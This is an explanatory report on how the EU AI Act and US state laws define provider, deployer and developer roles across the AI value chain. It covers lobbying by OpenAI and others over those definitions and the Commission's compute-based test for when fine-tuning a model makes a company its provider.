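# Developer, deployer and provider: how AI laws define who is responsible, and who shaped the definitions

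## What a role definition does, and how one gets into law

Laws on artificial intelligence define a few roles by what a company does with an AI system, then assign duties to each role. The two main roles in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 are provider and deployer. A provider develops a system or model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name, while a deployer uses one in its work. Colorado and the many US state bills that follow its approach use the roles of developer and deployer, and define a developer as a company that builds or substantially changes an AI system. The newest state laws, beginning with California's SB 53, apply to frontier developers, which are companies that train models using more than a set amount of computation.

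A company that fits none of a law's role definitions has no duties under that law, however much its work contributed to the result. Other laws, such as those on discrimination, may still apply. Colorado's 2024 statute defines deploying a high-risk system as using it, according to *AI Policy Defined*, a guide from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Under that wording, a bank that scores loan applicants can be a deployer, and so can a landlord who runs automated checks on tenants. Depending on how a law defines "developer", it may apply to a handful of frontier labs or to nearly any business that meaningfully modifies a system, according to MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation*.

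### The value chain and the hiring example

Few AI products come from one company. Regulators use the term "value chain" for the sequence of companies between the training of a model and the person its output affects. Even a short chain can make it difficult to decide who is responsible.

An employer screens job applicants with a tool that reads and ranks their CVs. It bought the tool from a software firm, which rents access to a frontier lab's general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks. The lab chose the training data and ran the tests. The software firm wrote the instructions that make the model rank applicants, and it sells the tool under its own brand. The employer describes the vacancy and decides how far down the ranking to read. MultiState uses nearly the same example, an HR-software company that embeds another firm's résumé-scoring model, to explain the "integrator",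 an extra role that some state bills have proposed.

Suppose the tool marks down people with gaps in their work history, and so rejects more mothers than fathers. If "developer" means a company that builds an AI system, the software firm is one, and the lab is one only if a bare model counts as a system. If it means a company that builds a system intended for hiring, the lab is not a developer, because it sold a model that wasn't intended for any particular use. If the word also covers anyone who substantially modifies a system, the software firm is a developer even if the lab is the original maker. The employer is a deployer under almost any wording. The applicant has no role or duties. RTR's *Actors*, a guide to the EU Act from Austria's telecoms regulator, lists six kinds of actor and does not count "affected persons" among them.

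### Two older models: product safety and data protection

The drafters of the EU Act took its roles largely from EU product law, as RTR notes. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the Act as a module of the New Legislative Framework, the product safety system that the EU set up in 2008 with standard responsibilities for manufacturers, importers and distributors. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) give the current definitions for consumer goods. A manufacturer makes a product, or has someone else design or make it, and markets it under its own name or trademark. An importer is an EU business that places a product from outside the EU on the EU market. A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain who makes the product available. A company's role depends on what it does with a particular product, so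 a shop can be the distributor of the goods it resells and the manufacturer of those it rebrands.

This system places nearly all responsibility on the manufacturer, which must check the product against the legal requirements before sale. In pharmaceutical regulation, a public authority takes part in that check. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), by Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, found that the Commission's original proposal likewise placed the vast majority of obligations on the provider.

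Responsibility for a product can also pass to someone else when the product is modified. Cooley's *The new blue EU updates key Blue Guide to products laws* (2022) sets out, in three parts, the test in the Commission's handbook on product rules, the Blue Guide, for when a modified product counts as a new one. First, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the initial risk assessment. Second, the nature of the hazard must have changed or the level of risk increased. Third, someone must put the modified product on the market or, where the rules cover it, into service. Whoever meets the test is the manufacturer of the new product and must put its own name and address on it. AI laws contain versions of this rule, called substantial modification.

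Product safety law fits AI imperfectly. A toaster is finished when it leaves the factory, whereas the lab in the hiring example keeps the model on its own servers and can change it later. In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, Kaminski and Selbst (2026) question the choice to treat AI systems as products rather than as bureaucratic processes. They point out that the Act's provisions on general-purpose AI, which came late in the drafting, depart from the product safety framework. They also note that the Act gives individuals no right of redress, although concern for fundamental rights was much of its stated motive.

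Data protection law divides responsibility differently, between controllers and processors. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller determines the purposes and means of processing personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and on its instructions. The EDPB's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021), from the board of EU data protection authorities, treat both as functional concepts, meaning that a company's role depends on what it actually does rather than on the label in a contract. A processor that starts setting its own purposes becomes a controller for that processing, and two companies that determine the purposes and means together are joint controllers.

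In the hiring example, the two models put the main burden for the screening on different companies, and neither puts it on the lab. Product law puts it on the software firm, which sold the tool under its name, while data protection law puts it on the employer, which decided to collect and assess the applicants' data.

### Why responsibility is hard to place

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that computing suffers from a problem of "many hands", in which many people contribute to an outcome and it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. She had in mind teams and software components. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue that the problem has changed because developers, who used to build other people's components into products they controlled themselves, now call services that the suppliers continue to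 run and control. Production, deployment and use are therefore split among companies that depend on one another.

The first problem is that companies often know little about the rest of the chain. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see, which is often only one or two steps away. The lab that built a model may not know that an employer uses it to rank job applicants, and the employer has no access to the training data. A proper risk assessment needs both kinds of knowledge, and Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many chains no company has enough of both to do one reliably. A bias in the model passes into every application built on it, and the firms downstream may notice only when something odd happens.

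Power is also uneven, because an application developer needs its AI supplier far more than the supplier, with its many customers, needs any one developer. Suppliers can therefore offer take-it-or-leave-it contracts, disclaim liability for what happens through their services, and claim the role of processor, which carries fewer legal duties. Cobbe and colleagues think the controller and processor roles misdescribe this relationship, because they make the customer, possibly a small company with no AI expertise, the legally dominant party and the firm that built and runs the technology its subordinate.

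They had a similar complaint about the draft AI Act. A customer that used an AI service for a purpose the provider had not intended would take over the provider's legal duties, including training and testing duties that the customer could not perform. The company that did the training would have no duties. They feared that some customers would pretend to comply. The final Act has separate duties for the makers of general-purpose models, which answers part of this criticism.

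According to a review of the paper in Jotwell, a journal of short legal reviews, most proposed accountability rules assume that some company has the power to control the system's inputs, structure or outputs, but often no company does. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls this problem "accountability fragmentation" and adds that a risk may arise only from the way several suppliers' technologies interact, rather than from any single decision. It proposes keeping the user of the system responsible while also holding each supplier responsible according to its contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm.

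These arguments are conceptual, and how complicated real supply chains are is partly unknown. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls the empirical documentation of who supplies whom relatively underdeveloped. Cobbe and colleagues themselves accept that some suppliers do nothing that meaningfully affects the outcome, and that a single organisation may sometimes be the right one to hold to account. In the hiring example, the three companies are easy to identify because there is a contract at each link, and a legislature could impose duties on all of them. Deciding what each company should answer for is harder, which makes the wording of a definition worth lobbying over.

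### Where outsiders can change a definition

Outside groups can start to influence a definition before there is a bill, since legislators and their staff seldom write definitions from scratch. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, produced a report on state AI legislation with a table of key terms and sample language for business obligations, and the Colorado legislature hosts a copy on its website. Once a sponsor has introduced a bill, companies and advocacy groups testify at hearings and send redlines, which are copies of the bill marked with the changes they want. Committees and both chambers can amend the text, and a governor can veto it or sign it on condition of later changes.

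Lobbyists have more institutions to approach in the EU. Kaminski and Selbst explain that the Commission proposes a law, then the directly elected Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, consider it, and the three usually settle the text in informal negotiations known as trilogues. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group critical of corporate lobbying, counted meetings on the AI Act in 2023 and found that corporate interests accounted for 66% of those with members of the Parliament and 86% of those with senior Commission officials. Through a freedom of information request, it also obtained 134 pages of detailed changes that Meta had sent to EU governments. The meeting counts are evidence of access, but the Meta document is more useful for tracing a definition because anyone can compare its wording with the final text.

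A law can still change after it is enacted. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved amendments to the AI Act that postponed many of its obligations. The Commission can also change certain parts of the Act without the full legislative process.

Agencies then interpret what legislators wrote. In the US federal system, an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments and must consider them before it issues the final version. Research is mixed on whether the comments matter. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, cite studies in which well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mention comments to reject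 them, which gives the rule a better chance in court. Their own study covers 2,664 comments on AI across 40 federal proposals and requests for information. After controlling for comment length, they found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters did, which gives little support to the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material.

Guidelines have less force than rules and in theory only explain the law, but companies do not always see them that way. The law firm Noerr complains in *EU's new Blue Guide* that the Commission sometimes expands legal definitions beyond their wording "under the guise of 'interpretative guidance'". A company that lost the argument over a definition in the legislature can try again when the guidelines are drafted, and so can its critics.

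### Four grades of evidence

Companies lobby on AI laws, and the laws sometimes come out as the companies wished. That alone does not show that the lobbying caused the result, and the record is clearer in some cases than in others. Claims of influence over a definition fall into four grades.

1. Adopted wording: someone asked for particular language in a document that survives, and lawmakers later put that language, or something very close to it, into the text.
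2. Movement in the direction asked: a request is on record and the text then moved that way, but in other words or only part of the distance.
3. Unattributed change: several parties wanted the change, or nobody has established why lawmakers made it.
4. Refused request: a request is on record and lawmakers kept the text as it was, or went the other way.

The EDPB refused one industry request when it finalised its data protection guidelines. During the 2020 consultation on the draft, the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2020) called the reference to a "broad" interpretation of controllership "somewhat misguided" and asked for a strictly functional one. The final 2021 version still calls for a "sufficiently broad" reading. Academics also wanted changes. In *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 07/2020*, McAuley, Edwards and colleagues (2020) asked the board to clarify how far technology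 providers influence the purposes and means of processing, especially where they hold much more power than their customers.

Matching wording is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because lawmakers and lobbyists copy from the same sources. MultiState reports that most state bills define artificial intelligence almost exactly as the OECD, an intergovernmental body, defines it. If a company recommends the OECD definition in a letter, the statute will probably use that wording, as it would have without the letter. States also copy from one another. Connecticut's 2025 bill, for example, reproduced most of Colorado's list of exempt technologies. Even adopted wording, the strongest grade of evidence, doesn't show whether lawmakers would have arrived at the same text unprompted.

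Timing can also mislead about who caused a change. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) says the 2026 amendments to the EU Act followed "sustained industry pressure", but in the same sentence it also cites concern that the EU would not have its compliance frameworks and guidance ready in time. This source alone is therefore not enough to attribute the delay to industry.

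Scholars have struggled for decades to prove regulatory capture, in which public bodies come to serve the companies they regulate. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, observe that several generations of research have shown mostly partial correlations between outcomes and the interests that benefit. Tran and colleagues, summarising Carpenter, write that a rule that suits one group does not by itself establish capture. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* reports that researchers identified 27 patterns of corporate capture in AI policy from news articles. Their method can catalogue tactics but cannot show who wrote a particular clause.

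The grades are biased toward influence that leaves a written record. A phone call to a bill's sponsor leaves no redline, and Meta's 134 pages became known only because someone asked for them. Where few records exist, influence may be greater than the grade indicates.

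## The EU AI Act: provider, deployer and the makers of general-purpose models

The EU AI Act went through four main versions between 2021 and 2024, and each treated the makers of general-purpose models differently. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 gave them no role. Lee and Chaudhry's *Obligations for general-purpose AI models* describes it as "conspicuously devoid of references to general-purpose AI". The proposal's two main roles were "provider" and "user", the latter roughly equivalent to today's "deployer". Whether a system was high-risk depended mostly on the purpose its provider intended for it. A model that could do many things had no such purpose, so it stayed outside the strict rules until a company put it to a listed use.

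The national governments began to fill this gap in the Council. In June 2022 the French presidency proposed articles on general-purpose AI systems, which OpenAI quoted in a white paper it sent to EU officials that September. The articles would have exempted a provider that had "explicitly excluded any high-risk uses" in the instructions for its system, unless the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". The Council's agreed position of December 2022 kept the exemption and this limit on it. General-purpose systems without an exemption would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, which the Commission was to adapt for them later.

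ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and its popularity surprised EU legislators (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, 2024). Parliament's position, adopted in June 2023, replaced "user" with "deployer" and gave duties to the providers of "foundation models", meaning powerful models trained on large quantities of data. These duties included preventing the generation of illegal content, disclosing whether copyrighted material was used in training, and carrying out risk assessments (Perrigo, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, TIME, 2023).

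The final Act, Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It kept Parliament's term "deployer" and changed "foundation model" to "general-purpose AI model". It does not treat these models as high-risk in themselves. Their makers have a separate, shorter list of duties, with more duties for makers of the most capable models.

### The definitions in Article 3

Article 3(3) defines a provider as a person or body that "develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model", or has one developed, and places it on the market "under its own name or trademark". For systems, but not models, putting into service also counts, which means supplying the system to a deployer for its first use or developing it for one's own use. The definition applies whether or not anyone pays.

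A company must therefore meet both parts of the definition, development and release, to be a provider. Stephenson Harwood's *The roles of the provider and deployer in AI systems and models* (2024) points out that a specialist firm that builds a hiring tool to a client's order may have no role under the Act, and so no duties, because it does not release the tool. The client is the provider, even if nobody on its staff could have built the tool. The specialist firm would fall under the Act if the tool contained a general-purpose model that the firm also sold separately.

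Point 4 defines a deployer as anyone "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional activity. The definition covers only systems, and Stephenson Harwood confirms that deployers have no duties for a general-purpose model on its own. One company can be both provider and deployer of the same system.

Point 68 defines a downstream provider as the provider of a system "which integrates an AI model", whether the provider made the model itself or gets it from another company under a contract. A downstream provider still has every duty that the Act attaches to its system. The label matters mainly for what the provider can ask of the model's maker.

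The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A chat application that a lab offers to the public is a general-purpose AI system, while the model it rents to software firms is a general-purpose AI model. A lab that offers both is the provider of each, under different rules. The Act defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, so whether a product is high-risk depends in large part on what its provider writes about it. The 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, left all of these definitions unchanged.

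### What model makers owe under Articles 53 and 55

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page gives every provider of a general-purpose model four main duties:

- keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it over on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model makers;
- give companies that intend to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations;
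- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

OpenAI's customer help page *EU AI Act* cites this article as the reason the company publishes training summaries. Models whose weights are openly published under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk.

The second duty partly addresses the problem that Cobbe and colleagues called the accountability horizon, because the lab must tell the software firm in the hiring example something about the model it is renting. But Article 53 doesn't require the lab to find out what its customers do with the model, and the lab can withhold trade secrets. The article also doesn't set any standard of quality, so the evaluation results that a lab must document can be poor.

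Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations of a computer, and the Commission can designate other models. Providers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

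Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) calls this approach "potentially misguided" for two reasons. First, it can apply only to general-purpose models, so the maker of a specialised model for finding security holes or for biological research has no duties under Article 55, however dangerous the model. Second, a "student" model can learn much of what a larger "teacher" model can do while using far less computation, and Commission guidance does not count the teacher's training towards the student's total.

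By comparison, the provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, govern the quality of its data, design it for human oversight and make it accurate and robust. The provider must also assess the system's conformity before sale and monitor it afterwards. Companies did not want these duties to apply to general-purpose models. Article 25 determines who else can become subject to them.

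### Article 25: how another company becomes the provider

A company that did not build a high-risk system becomes its provider through any of three acts, set out on the European Commission's *Article 25* page:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk. A substantial modification is one that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance or changes the intended purpose.
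3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general-purpose chat assistant, so that the system becomes high-risk.

RTR calls such a company a "quasi-manufacturer". Article 25 lets the two companies divide the obligations differently by contract when one merely rebrands the other's system, but not when it modifies the system or changes its purpose. The third act, changing the purpose, is the easiest to commit without noticing. An employer that sets up an ordinary chat assistant to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

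The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must still cooperate closely with the new provider and supply the necessary information, reasonably expected technical access and other assistance. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) specified that this help must include, where relevant, technical documentation good enough to assess compliance, a warning about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. The Omnibus also made breaches of these duties subject to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

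The original provider is exempt from all of this if it has clearly specified that its system is "not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". This exemption only makes sense for the third act, since a system that is already high-risk cannot be changed into one. It is also awkwardly drafted, because it disapplies the whole paragraph, including the sentence under which the original provider stops being a provider, while the words that follow mention only the duty to cooperate and hand over documentation. The exemption was probably meant to remove only that duty.

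A lab can easily add a sentence to its terms of use that bans customers from turning its system into a high-risk one. A customer who does so anyway becomes the new provider, with a full set of legal duties and no right to the lab's help under Article 25(2). Stephenson Harwood advises providers to include such a ban. Under the text of Article 25, it doesn't matter whether the lab enforces the ban or knows that customers ignore it. This protection may have limits, since Slaughter and May point to the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, which discuss the weaknesses of relying on terms of use alone.

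These rules all concern systems. A software firm that builds on a bare model makes a new system rather than changing an existing one, so it is the provider under the ordinary definition. A separate test, based on computation, determines when a company that modifies a model becomes that model's provider. Article 53 and Article 25(4) govern what the firm can ask of the lab that made the model. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs.

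The Omnibus also strengthened paragraph 4. In 2024 Stephenson Harwood described it as covering AI systems, tools, services, components and processes. The amended text also names AI models, and a breach can now lead to a fine. Suppliers cannot avoid paragraph 4 by ruling out high-risk use, and its open-source exemption does not cover general-purpose models. The stronger paragraph may be the most useful change in the Omnibus for a small firm that depends on a large lab. But it requires the two companies to reach an agreement without specifying how much the lab must concede, and a lab can still refuse to sell for high-risk use. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts.

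### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft asked for

Perrigo obtained OpenAI's white paper from the Commission through a freedom of information request, and TIME published it in full. The paper is unusually good evidence because OpenAI quotes the draft wording it objects to and proposes alternatives. An OpenAI spokesperson told TIME that the company had written it at policymakers' request.

OpenAI mainly argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk "by itself", although others could use it in high-risk ways, and that the company already controlled those uses. It reviewed sign-ups, and because customers reached the model through its servers, it could cut them off. It said it would not support using GPT-3 to determine whether someone was eligible for a job, but might support using it to suggest text for job postings.

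OpenAI also had a good objection to the Council's misuse clause. Under that clause, a provider that studied how people might misuse its system would acquire "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse and lose its exemption, while a provider that did no such study would keep it. OpenAI proposed deleting the clause and making the exemption depend on periodic assessments of misuse and reasonable measures against it.

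| OpenAI's request in 2022 | Final Act | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the misuse clause | Article 25 has no such clause | Movement in the direction asked |
| Require misuse assessments and countermeasures instead | Not a condition of the exit in Article 25 | Refused request |
| Do not class systems as high-risk for producing text that seems human | Labelling duties instead | Movement in the direction asked |
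| Exempt safety updates from "substantial modification" | Exempts changes planned in the initial assessment, with no exception for safety | Movement in the direction asked |
| Narrow the high-risk uses in employment and education | Exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk | Movement in the direction asked |

The final text makes it easier for labs to be exempt from high-risk duties than OpenAI's draft did, since it has neither the misuse clause nor the conditions. But the exemption covers less than it did in 2022, when it would have released the maker of a general-purpose system from the high-risk requirements. It now releases the maker only from helping a company that has taken over the provider's role. The duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply whatever the terms of use say. The Council kept the misuse clause in its December 2022 position, three months after the white paper,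 so OpenAI's argument had not persuaded the governments by then.

The change to the definition of "substantial modification" is more likely to have come from the Blue Guide than from OpenAI. The definition that the white paper quotes covered any change that affected compliance or altered the intended purpose. The final version excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in its initial assessment. That exclusion suits a company that updates its models constantly, but the Blue Guide's test for modified products already contained a similar condition.

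Perrigo reports that lawmakers dropped the proposal on human-seeming text, and quotes Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights, who said, "They got what they asked for." Perrigo compared the white paper with Parliament's position of June 2023 and called that position the final text, although Parliament still had to negotiate with the Council. Those negotiations did not restore the proposal. When OpenAI opposed it, the proposal was part of a draft report by two parliamentary committees and had not yet won a vote, and it never became Parliament's position.

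Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told TIME that a new exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI" on uses in employment and education. The exemption takes systems out of the high-risk category if they have no material effect on a human decision or merely assist with one. It would cover a tool that drafts job advertisements but not one that ranks applicants, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people.

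Google and Microsoft wanted the strictest requirements to fall on companies that explicitly set out to use AI for a high-risk purpose, rather than on those that build general-purpose systems. One practical reason is that the company that chooses the purpose knows who will be affected. The final Act divides the high-risk duties in this way, but the Commission's 2021 proposal already did so before the argument over general-purpose AI began. Perrigo also describes the two companies' position without quoting any wording from them. This belongs in the third grade, unattributed change. Parliament and the Council moved away from the original design and then partly returned to it, and the available evidence does not establish why.

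Corporate Europe Observatory's meeting counts show who had access, but not what they asked for. The group has also studied the last months of the negotiations, and argues that European start-ups were a more sympathetic public face for a demand that American companies shared.

### The French, German and Italian paper

In November 2023, with the negotiations nearly finished, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. They proposed mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct instead, with no sanctions at first.

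The French and German governments each had a young company to protect, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, which they hoped would compete with the American labs. Both companies argued publicly that the Act should regulate products rather than models. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, advised Mistral. Slaughter and May recall that the rules on general-purpose models "nearly derailed the whole process" because of concern for European models like Mistral's.

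The three governments did not get their main request, which was for codes of practice to replace legal duties. Articles 53 and 55 are binding, and the Commission can fine model providers that break them. The Act partly meets the request by giving codes a supplementary role. Until a European standard exists, a provider can demonstrate compliance by following an approved code, and one that doesn't must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The open-source exemption also suits Mistral, which had released model weights openly, but without documentary evidence that anyone requested that wording, it counts as an unattributed change.

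### The case for duties on model makers

Leufer summed up the white paper as "trust us to self-regulate". He said that OpenAI described its safeguards as industry-leading, but that companies refuse as soon as someone proposes making such safeguards the legal minimum. This is a fair criticism of the claim that GPT-3 should stay outside the high-risk category because OpenAI was already careful with it, but it is less fair to OpenAI's proposed wording, which would have written two of those safeguards into the law as conditions.

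More than fifty researchers and organisations, brought together by the AI Now Institute, argued in April 2023 that training creates risks in general-purpose AI that rules for applications alone cannot address. They also warned against letting developers avoid responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. Cobbe and colleagues raised a similar concern about customers that take on a provider's duties.

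The two sides disagree mainly about which company can prevent the harm. If the hiring tool marks down applicants with gaps in their work history, the cause may be the lab's training data or the software firm's instructions to rank by continuous experience. The firm can correct its instructions and test the rankings for bias, but it can't inspect or retrain the model. The lab can't test a general-purpose model against every job market in Europe. Articles 53 and 55 give the critics part of what they wanted by requiring documentation from every lab and evaluation from the largest, but Article 25 keeps the disclaimer.

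The Omnibus took a stricter approach when it banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if it markets a system for that purpose, or if such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. Forbidding the use in its terms does not by itself exempt a provider, so the ban is closer to the misuse clause of 2022 than to Article 25. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

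### The hiring example, and which duties apply now

The Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses. In the hiring example, the software firm is the provider of the tool, and also a downstream provider because the tool contains the lab's model. The lab is the provider of a general-purpose model, and the employer is a deployer. The firm has the longest list of duties, including checks on bias in any data it uses to train or test the tool. The employer must follow the instructions, monitor the tool, assign people to oversee it, keep logs and tell applicants that the tool is in use. The employer would also become a provider if it resold the tool under its own brand or substantially modified it.

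Few of these duties apply yet. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start. It postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 25 is in the postponed part of the Act, so the stronger duties to help downstream companies are also delayed.

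| Company | Duties in December 2026 | Added on 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | Article 53, plus Article 55 if the model has systemic risk | Written agreement with the software firm under Article 25 |
| Software firm | Staff training in AI, and transparency duties if the tool talks to applicants or generates content | All duties of a high-risk provider |
| Employer | Staff training in AI | Oversight, monitoring, logs and information for applicants |

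For now, the lab has more to do under the Act than the company that sells the hiring tool, although the legislators meant to put the heavier burden on the seller. The duties on model makers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Act's enforcement framework since 2 August 2026. Makers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The duty on staff training became lighter in July, and providers and deployers must now take measures to support the development of "AI literacy" rather than ensure a sufficient level of it.

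Some hiring tools may stay outside the high-risk rules for much longer. Under the Omnibus, a system already on the market by the starting date comes under those rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit is on the market by then, later units of the same type and model are treated the same way. If the software firm makes its first sale in November 2027 and does not significantly change the design, neither it nor a private employer has high-risk duties in 2028. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The rule is harder to apply to software that runs on a lab's model than to machines, because the lab may replace the model several times a year and the Omnibus does not specify whether that counts as a design change when the rest of the tool stays the same.

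The Omnibus also lets makers of models and deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. A lab that wants to examine its model for discrimination now has a clearer legal basis for using such data, but the law expressly creates no obligation to do so.

The software firm has one remedy it can use today. Since July the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) has explained how a firm can complain that a model provider has broken Articles 53 to 55, for example by failing to supply information about the model's limitations. The AI Office supervises the lab, while a national authority will supervise the hiring tool. If the lab built and sold the tool itself, the AI Office would supervise both. The Omnibus extended this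 power to cases where different companies in the same group make the model and the system.

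## The European Commission's guidelines: when changing a model makes a company its provider

The AI Act does not explain when a company that changes someone else's general-purpose model becomes that model's provider. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, mentions only that companies may modify or fine-tune models "into new models". Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller dataset, to change how it behaves. The European Commission supplied the missing explanation in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* in July 2025, two weeks before the duties on model makers began to apply.

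The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But the Commission alone enforces the duties on model makers, and it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. Until a court disagrees, they largely determine who counts as a provider, even though neither Parliament nor the Council voted on them.

### What counts as a general-purpose model

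The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks. Companies cannot easily check whether a model meets that definition, so the Commission added a criterion they can measure. A model should count as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. Developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a large amount of data. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at this level and another 126 that might reach it.

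The criterion is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its developer used 10^24 operations to train it. An unusually versatile model can count as general-purpose even if it was trained with less computation than the threshold. The Commission concedes that computation is "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but chose it because companies can estimate it fairly easily.

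### The one-third test and a worked example

A company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) gives a formula for estimating these amounts for large language models:

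training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Developers divide text into word fragments called tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations. The threshold is a third of that, or 2 × 10^24. Suppose another company fine-tunes this model with 10^22 operations, enough for about 17 billion tokens. The fine-tuning uses 1/600 of the original computation, which is 1/200 of the threshold.

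If the software firm in the hiring example fine-tuned the same model on 50,000 past job applications of 1,000 tokens each, going through them once, it would use about 3 × 10^19 operations. The threshold is more than 60,000 times that amount.

Often a company doesn't know how much computation went into the original model. If it cannot reasonably be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of a fixed threshold. That is a third of 10^25 (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

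| Version of the test, for a base model of 6 × 10^24 | Line | Does fine-tuning with 10^22 cross it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation text, April 2025 | About 3 × 10^21 | Yes |
| Final guidelines, original computation known | 2 × 10^24 | No |
| Final guidelines, original computation unknown | About 3.3 × 10^22 | No |

In this example, the fallback threshold is one-sixtieth of the main one. A company that modifies the model with 10^23 operations becomes its provider only if it doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original. Labs that keep this figure secret can therefore cause customers to become providers when they otherwise would not. The Commission reduces this problem by accepting estimates with an error margin of 30%, which a modifier may be able to make from the number of parameters and training tokens.

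Because the main test is relative, the threshold also rises with the computation used to train the original model. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, it is about 1.7 × 10^26, or seventeen times the level at which the Act presumes that a newly trained model poses systemic risk. The Commission argues that training a larger model on the same additional data takes more computation, so a fixed threshold would treat the same change differently depending on the model's size. This is a good reason for a relative test if the amount of added data is what matters, but it doesn't show that a third is the right share.

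The Commission does not appear to have revised either figure. The page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists only the version of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 2026 dates for the guidelines but reports the same level of 10^23, and in September 2026 Slaughter and May still described an approach based on computation. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology requires it, and expects more modifiers to become providers as they use more computation.

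### Who answers for a cheap change

The Blue Guide's test for modified products is based on whether the hazard has changed, while the one-third test is based mostly on how much computation the modifier used. A change that takes little computation can still matter a great deal. For example, if the software firm's past applications came from an employer that favoured unbroken careers, 3 × 10^19 operations may be enough to train the model to favour them too.

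The firm would still be the provider of its hiring tool, and from December 2027 it would be responsible for the tool as a high-risk system. But if it only published the modified model for others to build on, it would have no duties as a model provider. A company that used the modified model could ask the original lab about the original model, but nobody would have to tell it about the change.

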